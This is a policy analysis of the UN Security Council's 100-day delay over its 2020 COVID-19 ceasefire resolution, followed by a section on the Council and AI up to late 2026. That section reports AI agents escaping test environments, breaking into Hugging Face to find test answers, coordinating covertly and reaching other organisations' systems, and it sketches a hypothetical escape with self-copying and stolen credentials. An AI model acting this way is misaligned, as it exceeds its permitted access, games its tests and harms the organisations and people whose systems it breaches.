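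In her September briefing, DiCarlo said that the UN needed leadership from the Council and support from "Member States with leverage" to change the calculations of warring parties. On this view, the text of an early resolution would have mattered less than what powerful governments were prepared to do to support it, such as pressing their own allies to stop fighting. An early resolution might have started such an effort. But the governments that would have had to make it had insisted on exempting their own counter-terrorism operations, and nothing in their conduct that spring suggests that they were ready to put pressure on anyone.

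The local explanation is therefore stronger for most wars. The delay may have cost some lives, most plausibly in Colombia, where a ceasefire was working and those observing it needed a reason to continue. Crisis Group, which had argued for speed from the beginning, conceded in August that there were "strong reasons to doubt" that an early resolution would have preserved the first ceasefires. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many deaths an early resolution would have prevented, and the data do not allow one.

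### Resolution 2565 and pauses for vaccination

The Council tried again in February 2021, when the first vaccines were becoming available. In resolution 2565, members called for a "sustained humanitarian pause" in local conflicts so that health workers could vaccinate people there.

A pause for vaccination was a more promising request than a general ceasefire, because a vaccination campaign has a definite task and an end date, and neither side has to give up its war aims to allow it. Fighters had agreed to such pauses before, for polio campaigns. These "Days of Tranquillity" worked best when organisers kept them apart from wider efforts to make peace, according to United States Institute of Peace research cited by Wise and colleagues. Short pauses for purposes such as delivering relief supplies or recovering bodies from the battlefield are also fairly common. According to Elhardt, they made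 up about a fifth of the ceasefires in the ETH Zurich and Oslo dataset.

There is little evidence that anyone used resolution 2565. In May 2021 Lowcock, the humanitarian chief, told the Council that deadly fighting had continued despite the global ceasefire call and had worsened in some areas, according to Global Issues' *Tools to protect civilians in conflict exist, but not the will* (2021). In September, seven months after the vote, Christian Aid was still asking, in *International Day of Peace*, for parties to urgently honour the February call.

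The Edinburgh tracker closed in March 2022 with 101 entries, only 25 more than a year earlier. PeaceRep's *Final Update to the Ceasefires in a Time of Covid-19 Tracker* (2022) reports that attempts to pause fighting had referred "only marginally (if at all)" to the pandemic or the ceasefire call. This suggests that resolution 2565 did not produce many local pauses for vaccination, although journalists may have missed some.

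A pause in the fighting might have saved many lives in Myanmar. The army seized power there on 1 February 2021, and later that year the Delta variant overwhelmed the health system. The UN's envoy, Christine Schraner Burgener, spent much of the year trying to get the junta and its opponents to cooperate against COVID-19, partly in the hope of restoring some trust between them. The army instead targeted doctors and nurses, whom it accused of leading the opposition to the coup.

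## Why the Council took so long: the explanations compared

No Council member opposed a ceasefire in principle in 2020, yet the Council took 100 days to ask for one. Members spent the first 22 days, up to 14 April, mainly on the name of the virus, sanctions and counter-terrorism. For the next 24 days they looked for wording about the WHO that both the United States and China would accept. The remaining 54 days came after the United States rejected that wording on 8 May.

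Diplomats and scholars have offered four main explanations. They overlap, but each leads one to expect somewhat different behaviour from the members.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

In an August 2020 commentary, International Crisis Group concluded that "big power tensions" had caused the Council to underperform, as they had on many other issues. On this view, the United States and China cared more about embarrassing each other than about the resolution, and would have found something else to fight over if not the WHO.

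If this is right, the quarrel should have moved to a new subject as each was settled, and continued after the vote. Both happened. The United States gave up its demand to name Wuhan, pressed for language on transparency, and then refused any mention of the WHO. In September 2020, nearly three months after the vote, the US ambassador, Kelly Craft, accused China in the Council of "unleashing this plague onto the world". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, replied that the United States was spreading "a political virus", according to Gowan's *The UN at Crossroads of COVID-19*.

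Rivalry explains the timing less well, because it was present throughout. The two governments were already at odds on 2 April, when both let the General Assembly praise the WHO. They were still at odds on 7 May, when their diplomats in New York were ready to settle, and in late June, when they did settle. Some other factor must explain why a deal was possible in some weeks and not in others.

### Habitual slowness on threats other than war

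Farrall and Michaelsen (2021), in *The UN Security Council's response to Covid-19*, call the Council's weak response "more predictable than surprising". They describe three habits that have become more entrenched. The Council hesitates over threats other than war, and is poorly equipped for them, even when it has relevant precedents. It struggles to act when permanent members are in conflict. Even when everything else fails, it can still do "reliably well on process".

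Farrall and Michaelsen's point that the Council habitually struggles when permanent members disagree is a version of the rivalry explanation, but they treat the problem as normal for the Council rather than a product of 2020. Their point about process fits the events of March, when members agreed within about two weeks on a way to vote in writing but could not agree on what to say about the pandemic.

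In *The UN Security Council and Non-Traditional Security Threats*, Goodwin (2022) suggests why new kinds of threat might be especially difficult. A permanent member can usually object only to what a draft would do when the subject is a war, but when it is a disease or the climate, the member can also use its veto to stop the Council from treating the matter as a security threat at all. Something like this happened in July 2020, when Germany dropped a proposed resolution on climate and security after the United States promised to veto it.

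Goodwin also traces Council members' earlier positions on pandemics, which help in judging whether the objections to Estonia's press statement in March 2020 were sincere. At a Council debate in 2011, Russia, South Africa and India questioned whether the Council was the place to discuss pandemics. South Africa's objection in 2020 therefore repeated a position it had taken more than eight years earlier, and was probably sincere. China, by contrast, had voted for the Ebola resolution, and Goodwin reports that Russia and Ethiopia were the only members that did not support a broader approach to such threats at a debate in 2017. China's doubts in March 2020 look more like a way to avoid a discussion of its own conduct.

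By mid-April, members had largely stopped arguing about whether the pandemic was the Council's business, with 78 days of the 100-day delay remaining. This suggests that habit was not the main cause.

The best evidence for habit comes from the period before the ceasefire appeal. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and Estonia proposed the first text 48 days later. With Ebola, the Council had issued a press statement a month before the WHO's declaration. But this evidence is ambiguous, because almost all the known COVID-19 cases in February 2020 were in China. Members may have held back because a Council meeting on the virus would have been about events inside a permanent member's territory.

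### Doubt that a resolution would do any good

In 2014 it was fairly clear what the Council could do about Ebola. As International Crisis Group points out, the UN had peacekeepers in Liberia who could help with logistics, and many aid workers in Guinea and Sierra Leone. The United States was largely coordinating the international effort, so the Council had an existing response to support.

By March 2020 COVID-19 had reached every inhabited continent. Some of the countries it hit first, such as Iran and Italy, had little or no UN humanitarian or security presence, and no major power was organising a global response. Most diplomats thought Tunisia's first draft went too far by including passages on training medics and developing a vaccine. One European official said the Council should not "bite off more than it can chew". Rushton and Voss (2022), in *The United Nations Security Council and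 health emergencies*, argue more generally that the Council's contribution in a health crisis may be mostly symbolic.

According to this explanation, members let the dispute drag on because delay did them little harm. Governments could close borders and buy ventilators without a resolution. A diplomat who expected the text to change nothing had little reason to use up favours in Washington or Beijing to get it passed. Crisis Group writes that the ceasefire "was not anyone's overwhelming priority", even though everyone could support it in theory.

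If so, efforts to end the deadlock should have been weak, and there is good evidence that they were. France and Tunisia declined to force a vote in early May, and the talks made little progress for about a month after 21 May. When the 90-day pause ran out at the end of September, "nobody bothered to mark its passing", Gowan writes.

However, doubt that the resolution would matter cannot explain how the deadlock began. Members should find it easy to agree on a text they don't expect to matter, since they lose little by voting for it. Such doubt can only explain why they left a dispute unresolved once they had one.

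### Decisions by particular people

One diplomat told Crisis Group that the whole process was "trivial". On this account, China and the United States put "throwing political punches" ahead of a resolution, and the other members let them. This criticizes all fifteen members and implies that they could have behaved differently, so the Council's structure alone does not explain the delay.

Several turning points do match decisions by individuals. Trump halted funding to the WHO on 14 April. US diplomats had let the General Assembly praise the agency twelve days earlier, but after the halt they refused to mention it. Someone in Washington, whose name is not public, rejected the compromise of 7 May. France and Tunisia did not try referring to the Assembly's resolution until June.

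Washington's decision to reject the compromise probably caused the most delay. If the United States had accepted it, the Council could have adopted the resolution about 46 days after the appeal, so the decision may account for roughly half of the delay. Rivalry surely influenced the decision, but US diplomats in New York worked under the same rivalry and had been ready to accept the wording.

Murphy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the UN Security Council*, reports a broader version of this argument from the legal scholar Brunnée, who saw American leadership as the main difference between 2014 and 2020. President Barack Obama had been willing to persuade the other permanent members over Ebola, while the Trump administration wanted to be less involved abroad. Murphy partly agrees but notes that even Obama's government had to be convinced that the Council was needed. Murphy argues that the permanent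 members unite only when a threat has grown too large for their separate positions to matter.

Writing in late April, when the world had recorded about 205,000 COVID-19 deaths, Murphy thought rising deaths, especially in the United States, might bring that moment closer. The prediction was poor, since the United States was already the worst-hit country when it broke silence on 8 May, objecting to the draft resolution.

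The Council's next resolution on the pandemic gives some support to the argument about leaders. Members discussed vaccines on 17 February 2021, about a month after President Joe Biden took office, and adopted resolution 2565 nine days later, though they had probably begun drafting it before the meeting. The United States and China were still rivals, so the change of president may have helped. But by then members had also accepted that the pandemic was the Council's business, and vaccines gave them something specific to ask for.

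### Response times in 2001, 2014 and 2020

The Council's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to Ebola offer a rough test of these explanations.

| Crisis | Resolution | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1368 | The attacks | 1 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | 2177 | Letter from three presidents asking for help | 20 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | 2177 | WHO emergency declaration | 41 |
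| COVID-19, 2020 | 2532 | Guterres's ceasefire appeal | 100 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 2532 | WHO emergency declaration | 153 |

The figure for 2001 is not strictly comparable with the others because an outbreak, unlike an attack, has no obvious date. The two epidemics are easier to compare. The Council took five times as long to adopt a resolution on COVID-19 as on Ebola counting from a request for action, and almost four times as long counting from the WHO's declaration.

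When counted from the start of each outbreak, however, the Council's response to COVID-19 was faster than its response to Ebola. Murphy says that the permanent members took nine months to recognise how serious Ebola was, while resolution 2532 came six months after the first reports of a new disease in Wuhan. The Council was therefore not especially quick in 2014 either. The shorter delay does not make 2020 a success, since COVID-19 had killed about half a million people when the Council acted, compared with about 2,500 for Ebola.

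The Council issued a press statement on the day of the 11 September attacks in 2001. Members met at noon the next day, stood to adopt a resolution as a mark of respect, and finished by 12.42, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, ‘in Strongest Terms’, Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001). The victim was a permanent member, and no one present was accused of anything. The resolution did not name the attackers, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan condemned them "whoever they may be". China's ambassador called the attacks an open challenge to the whole international community. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, passed on President Vladimir Putin's message that Russia knew terrorism very well and understood how Americans felt.

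Resolution 1368 also required little of states. The Council called on them to work together to bring those responsible to justice and to step up their efforts against terrorism, but set no specific tasks or deadlines. It saved the demanding measures for resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September, 17 days after the attacks. In that resolution, as Goodwin explains, members used Chapter VII to require every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism.

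Nobody blamed a permanent member, or any other government, for Ebola. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that the disease "was not the making of any of our countries", according to the UN press release. The Council asked states for more than it had in resolution 1368, including medical staff, field hospitals and open borders, but governments were free to ignore these requests. The United States had already announced a large aid effort, and Ban Ki-moon presented a new UN emergency health mission at the same meeting.

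In 2020 one permanent member accused another of causing the crisis or making it worse, and wanted the Council to say so. Members asked states to do almost nothing about the disease itself, but they did ask them to stop fighting. That request affected the permanent members' own military operations, a problem members settled by mid-April by exempting counter-terrorism.

The comparison supports the rivalry explanation most, because the Council was much slower in the only case where a permanent member was accused. The comparison also weakens the idea that a symbolic text takes longer because it has little use, since resolution 1368 was largely symbolic and took a day.

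The 17 days before resolution 1373 show roughly how long a united Council needed to agree on a substantial text, though one far more demanding than resolution 2532. The first 22 days of the COVID-19 talks look fairly normal by that standard, and by the 20 days from the presidents' letter to the Ebola resolution, but the 78 days that followed were unusual.

### The vetoes over aid to Syria in July 2020

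Within a week of adopting resolution 2532, Council members were deadlocked again, this time over humanitarian aid in the Syrian war. Since 2014 the Council had authorised UN agencies to bring aid across Syria's borders after notifying the Syrian government. The authorisation was due to expire on 10 July, and the penholders, Belgium and Germany, had circulated a draft renewal on 16 June.

China and Russia vetoed a text that would have kept two crossings from Turkey open for a year. The United Nations' *Letter dated 7 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020) records 13 votes in favour. On 8 July, a Russian draft to keep one crossing open for six months got only four votes. On 10 July, China and Russia vetoed a second text from the penholders, which would have kept two crossings open for six months, and a second Russian draft failed that evening. The Council adopted resolution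 2533 on 11 July, a day after the old authorisation had run out, keeping one crossing open for a year.

In this dispute, China and Russia stressed the Syrian government's sovereignty, and Russia wanted to phase out the crossings altogether. The disagreement had little to do with COVID-19 and nothing to do with the WHO. Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) traces it back several years. Members renewed the arrangement unanimously until 2016, China and Russia began to abstain in 2017, and a draft renewal was vetoed in December 2019, before the pandemic.

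The pandemic entered the talks through the argument over sanctions. China proposed an amendment, copied from resolution 2532, "recognizing" the measures Guterres had proposed for countries in conflict. All fifteen members had voted for those words ten days earlier, but the amendment got eight votes, one too few, apparently because everyone took the words to refer to Guterres's call for waiving sanctions.

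Reinl's *On coronavirus or conflict, UN struggles to remain relevant* quotes Germany's ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, who complained in early July of poor cooperation over Syria and Libya as well as the virus. "There is no doubt that multilateralism has seen better times," he said.

The Syria vetoes count against the view that the Council is slow mainly on unfamiliar threats, because aid to civilians in a war is ordinary Council business. They also suggest that "US-China rivalry" is too narrow a description of the Council's divisions. The main division over Syria set Russia and China against the Western members, whereas Russia and the United States had wanted the same counter-terrorism exemption over COVID-19.

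General hostility among the permanent members does not always block a resolution on a disease. Crisis Group calls 2014 a difficult year for UN diplomacy because of Syria and Ukraine, yet Council members united over Ebola. The permanent members' dispute over COVID-19 itself probably mattered more in 2020.

The two sets of negotiations also differed in how hard the penholders pushed. Belgium and Germany put two drafts to a vote within four days, although diplomats widely expected the first veto. They faced an expiry date, and people in northwest Syria would lose aid if they missed it. They got a resolution 25 days after their first draft, though most members considered it a poor one. France and Tunisia had no expiry date and never risked a veto. This fits the view that the delay over COVID-19 lasted partly because it seemed to do little harm.

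The Syria votes also help to rule out remote working as a major cause of the delay in resolution 2532. Security Council Report thinks written voting may have made compromise harder, because members normally had to wait 24 hours for one result before voting on the next draft. But Germany, as president, shortened one of the votes to two hours. The procedure delayed the Council by hours or days, while the WHO deadlock lasted eleven weeks.

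### How the explanations fit together

The evidence fits a combination of rivalry, low stakes and individual decisions. The United States and China had a reason to fight over the text because one was accusing the other. The other members let the fight continue because few expected much from the resolution. Decisions in Washington in April and May then made the delay much longer than it needed to be. The Council's slowness on new threats is the weakest explanation for the 100 days, though it may help explain why nobody proposed a text before mid-March.

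Three cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. The 2020 crisis differed from the other two in several ways at once. It was global, a permanent member was accused, members were working from home, and the Council was addressing every war in the world. Any of these could have slowed the talks, and in no case did only one of them change. The comparison also includes only crises that led to a resolution. Germany's climate proposal has no response time because it never reached a vote, so a table of adopted texts makes the Council look faster than it is.

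Larger studies avoid some of these problems, but they measure something different. In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) examined how long 276 episodes of civil conflict took to reach the Council's agenda. The time ranged from six days for Libya in 2011 to about twenty years for the North-South war in Sudan, and many conflicts never reached the agenda at all. The interests of the permanent members affected the timing, but so did the severity of the conflict, the interests of the elected members and the extent of disagreement within both groups. The elected members could have a larger effect than the permanent ones.

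In *Selective Attention*, Lundgren and Klamberg (2022) studied the Council's agenda from 1989 to 2019 and found that members were more likely to discuss conflicts on which their interests diverged. They suggest that when interests differ widely, at least one member is likely to care enough to raise the subject.

These studies cover civil wars, not epidemics, and they examine the step before negotiation, where no member has a veto. Still, they give reason not to assume that rivalry keeps a subject out of the Council. In 2020 members discussed COVID-19 in nearly all their meetings on particular countries and themes, as Security Council Report noted shortly before the vote, but they still could not agree on a resolution about it.

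## 2023 to December 2026: how the Council has dealt with AI so far

Council members have also discussed artificial intelligence (AI) often, apparently without adopting a resolution on it. They have not yet had to act on it quickly. In an AI emergency, meaning sudden cross-border harm from the misuse or uncontrolled behaviour of an AI system, governments would have to make decisions within hours or days. The closest case so far was a series of security breaches in the summer of 2026, which members discussed more than two months later.

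### Meetings and statements before September 2026

The United Kingdom called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, where speakers discussed the technology's risks and benefits, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a second formal meeting, which the United States convened in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. South Korea made an open debate on AI the main event of its Council presidency. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) previewed that debate, held on 24 September 2025. Members also hosted informal meetings on narrower subjects, including one on AI and hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates held in December 2023.

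None of these meetings appears to have led to a resolution, or to a presidential statement devoted to AI. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with Denmark, France and Greece. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four governments recognised AI's potential for peace and security and the risks of using it irresponsibly. The statement commits only those four governments.

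In September 2026 members negotiated some wording on new technology for a presidential statement on terrorism, which would be their first on that subject in five years. They were due to adopt it on 11 September, 25 years after the attacks on the United States. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes the talks as reportedly tense, partly because of the new wording on technology. The Council has often agreed quickly on terrorism, and the 11 September briefing was about militants using AI and drones, a practice no government defends. If members struggled over a few phrases there, they would probably find it harder to agree on a text about the behaviour of AI systems themselves.

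### The breaches of summer 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) built by the American company OpenAI escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the agents were looking for the answers to their test exercise.

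*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, in its own reconstruction, put the number of actions the agents took over the five days at about 17,600. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents played a part in a previous incident, in May. Anthropic, a rival developer, has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Barrot writes that in one group of incidents, Claude models entered a company's infrastructure and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities, although they were not supposed to have internet access.

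According to published accounts, the damage in these cases was to companies' computer systems, and none required the Council to act within days. The cases matter here mainly because they make uncontrolled behaviour by an AI system less hypothetical. They also show that the facts available in the first weeks can come largely from the companies involved. Much of what is known about the July breach comes from OpenAI, whose agents caused it, and Hugging Face, whose systems were breached. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, did not publish its own description until September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the panel found the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

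On 23 September, the day the Council met on AI, Australia's prime minister told a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had also gained access to a government database of health statistics. A headline in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks*, an article on the technology site iTnews, identifies the database as a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

### How long the Council took to meet

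France asked for the meeting because of the summer's incidents, according to Barrot. The Council met 76 days after the July breach began and 72 days after it ended. By coincidence, its first meeting on COVID-19 came after a similar delay, 70 days from the WHO's emergency declaration. The comparison is loose, because the breach was over within five days, while the pandemic was still spreading when the Council met.

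It is unclear whether any state asked for an urgent meeting in July or August. The Council's rules would have allowed one, and no permanent member could have vetoed it. France held the presidency in September, and in the middle of that month *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (Journal du Net, 2026) reported that the Council was expected to meet the following week. Ministers come to New York for the General Assembly in September, so the timing made it easier to get foreign ministers and chief executives to attend. The 72 days therefore reflect how urgent governments thought the matter was, more than how fast the Council can meet.

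### What the speakers asked for on 23 September

It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. Barrot chaired. France had to justify the Council's involvement, and mainly pointed to misuse. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

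That was a cautious choice, because the Council already deals with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and a warning about people using AI to build such weapons fits that work. The Council has no obvious precedent for an AI system that breaks into computers without being told to. Barrot warned about such systems more directly in his October essay, where he writes that models acting outside the limits set by their designers are a very real threat.

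At the meeting, he urged governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He said AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks (Shang and Tan, 2026, in Xinhua's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). He also compared the moment to the start of the atomic age.

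Four outside speakers briefed the members: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for Bengio's call for licensing, on Stanciuc.

| Speaker | Requests about incidents | Other requests |
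|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism | Licences for the most advanced AI; international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design |
| Altman | Fast and accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
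| Amodei | A system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security | An agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify what AI can do; common tests for misuse and loss of control |
| Delangue | Measures such as mandatory sharing of the full record of what an agent did | More use of open-source AI, to spread control more widely |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, even though they disagreed about much else. Bengio told members that the dangers were "real and imminent", while Delangue warned against fear-based stories about AI and thought the greatest risk was that a few companies and countries would have much more powerful AI than everyone else. Governments plainly lack good incident reporting. Without a shared definition of an incident, one government may treat a breach as an emergency while another regards it as a company's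 private matter.

Altman's and Amodei's requests call for some caution because their companies' products had caused the incidents, and common standards might suit large developers that can afford to meet them. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence of dangerous behaviour. He disputed the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying that they can.

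Most of these proposals would also take a long time to carry out. Amodei, for instance, spoke of narrow agreements that every country could support. The Council could in principle impose such rules itself, as it did in 2001 on the financing of terrorism. But any permanent member could veto them, and one had argued against global rules at the meeting.

### Where the permanent members stood

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes him as saying that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He instead offered allies and partners a share in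 the technology's benefits.

Kratsios was objecting to standing rules and institutions. His reported remarks do not show how the United States would respond to a request for Council action during a crisis. The administration does accept some international arrangements, and President Trump agreed on one with China two days later. But the developers involved in the incidents France cited were American, so a Council resolution about such an incident would probably have criticised, or at least asked something of, companies based in a country with a veto. The United States had convened the Council's second meeting on AI less than two years earlier, so its position may depend a good deal on who is president.

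China took nearly the opposite view of the UN's role. Fu Cong, its ambassador, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide and for a framework with broad support. He also asked governments to keep improving their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Of the three positions that mattered most for a veto, China's is the only one for which the reports mention emergency response.

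Fu's speech also attacked the United States without naming it. He warned against forming a "clique" in technology and forcing other countries to take sides, and accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He insisted that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. China would therefore more readily support a UN framework that also limited American attempts to restrict access to technology. That framework need not come from the Security Council. Fu stressed a greater voice for developing countries, which the General Assembly offers and the Council mostly does not, and promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization that China has sponsored in Shanghai.

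Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide on the controls for itself. He also said any international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments, Shang and Tan report. Requiring consensus would give every participant something like a veto. The emphasis on governments also fits poorly with a meeting at which three chief executives spoke.

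The United Kingdom's position was closest to France's. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the company chiefs were telling governments "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. He wanted a single set of global standards, but planned to pursue it through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) presents the main division as one between the United States and China over global guardrails. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) likewise contrasts American opposition with a China that is "not opposed" to oversight within the UN. That division is real, but Russia's preference for national control puts it nearer to the United States than to China on this point. Russia and the United States had also wanted the same freedom of action on counter-terrorism in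 2020.

### The AI incident channel

On 25 September, two days after the Council meeting, Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington with an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced the channel and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits in a fact sheet, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

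China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the statement as light on details. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Both sides have acknowledged the channel, but very little is public about how it would operate. The reports on the two statements do not specify what counts as an incident, which offices would answer a call, or whether and how soon either government must report an accident at one of its own companies. These details would determine how useful the channel is. If each government reports only what it chooses to, the two may use the channel to reassure each other in a crisis but give each other little warning.

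A direct line between two governments could be much faster than a Council negotiation, since nobody has to agree on a text. Its most valuable use may be to prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it leaves out everyone else. The July breach involved an American developer and a platform that Barrot calls Franco-American, and the Australian one involved an American developer and the Australian government. China was not a party to either, so the channel might not have been used, and France and Australia would have had to get their information some other way.

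Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. These principles could be important, particularly the military one, but they do not explain how the incident channel is supposed to work.

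### The gaps identified in "Aware but Unwired"

Two weeks before the September briefing, the same centre at New York University published *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a study of the Council and AI. Its title sums up the argument. Members have heard plenty of warnings and held several discussions, including an informal one on 2 September about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, but the Council has few working connections to people who understand the technology. The study names five gaps:

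- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- The existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It is underdeveloped how AI bears on a finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39, which opens the Council's enforcement powers.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

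The second and fifth gaps concern the Council's ordinary work, and members could tolerate them in an emergency, but the other three would matter within hours.

The Council has less access to expert help on AI than on epidemics. During the Ebola outbreak in 2014, members could turn to the WHO, which had established procedures for reporting outbreaks and declaring emergencies. The UN's scientific panel on AI can explain the technology to members, as Bengio did in September, but the Council has no regular arrangement for consulting it, and the panel's account of the July breach came about two months after the event. In the first days of an incident, members would depend on the developer and its home government for most of their information.

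The gap on responsibility varies by case. In July it was fairly clear whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has written publicly about the incident. Tracing the agents would be much harder if no company came forward, or if someone had modified a freely available model and hidden their tracks. Knowing which company built a system would also not settle whether that company's government bears any responsibility. A rogue agent from a private company is a poor fit for the Council, which according to the study was designed for identifiable actors whose conduct can be traced to them.

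Council members have never had to decide whether an AI incident could be a threat to the peace under Article 39. The lack of a settled doctrine would not necessarily stop them, because they can decide this politically and quickly, as they did with Ebola. But without one, a government that dislikes a draft can more easily argue that the subject is outside the Council's mandate, as China and South Africa did in March 2020.

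The study favours adapting existing tools, for example through regular briefings on AI and more use of expert groups. It argues that a new subsidiary body or agenda item would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. For an agenda item, this is a political judgement, since nine votes are enough under the Charter. The judgement seems sound, because a new item would achieve little if the United States opposed it and then refused to cooperate.

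### The debate of 24 November and the new expert group

The Council returned to AI on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. UN News mostly highlighted remarks about weapons. Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future" and told members that they had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. A week earlier in Geneva, about 100 countries had tried and failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the UN News report republished in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* of 24 November (2026).

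Fu Cong largely repeated China's September position. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he asked governments not to define national security too broadly or put up technological barriers, and again called the UN the main channel for governing technology. Neither report mentions a proposal for what the Council should do in an AI emergency.

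An informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November. This was a smaller development than the debate, but it may matter more for readiness. If the group meets regularly and can call on outside specialists, it could begin to fill the first gap that *Aware but Unwired* describes. It is too new to judge, and an informal group cannot take decisions for the Council. But diplomats who already know whom to phone and have argued about what an "incident" is would at least start a crisis negotiation better informed.

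Governments have meanwhile taken incident reporting to other forums. In November, President Macron held talks in Paris and online with around 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he said afterwards that they had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, independent public assessments of advanced models, and accountability for developers. The Élysée published the resulting text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. It refers to a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

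Guterres has set the most ambitious timetable. In late November he urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year (Euronews, *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue the plan. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency that would cover human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes all five permanent members of the Council, but it cannot make binding decisions.

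## What the 2020 deadlock implies for a sudden AI emergency

Council members have never negotiated a text in the middle of an AI emergency, so this section applies the lessons of 2020 to an invented one. Suppose a company in one of the five permanent members is testing a group of AI agents, and some of them escape on a Monday morning. They copy themselves onto rented servers in a dozen countries and use stolen passwords to get more computing power, disrupting hospital bookings, card payments and port traffic in about 30 states. The company needs most of a day to realise that the agents are its own. It can then stop the copies on its own machines, but not those abroad.

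No AI emergency on this scale has happened. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the known damage was to companies' systems and the breach ended within five days.

In the invented case, the affected governments would want the company's records of what the agents had done, and would look to the government of the permanent member where the company is based (the host government) to make the company hand them over. They would also want every other state to shut down the copies on its territory, and some assurance that the incident was an accident and not an attack. A resolution could help with all of this if members agreed on one.

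### The disputes of 2020 and their likely counterparts

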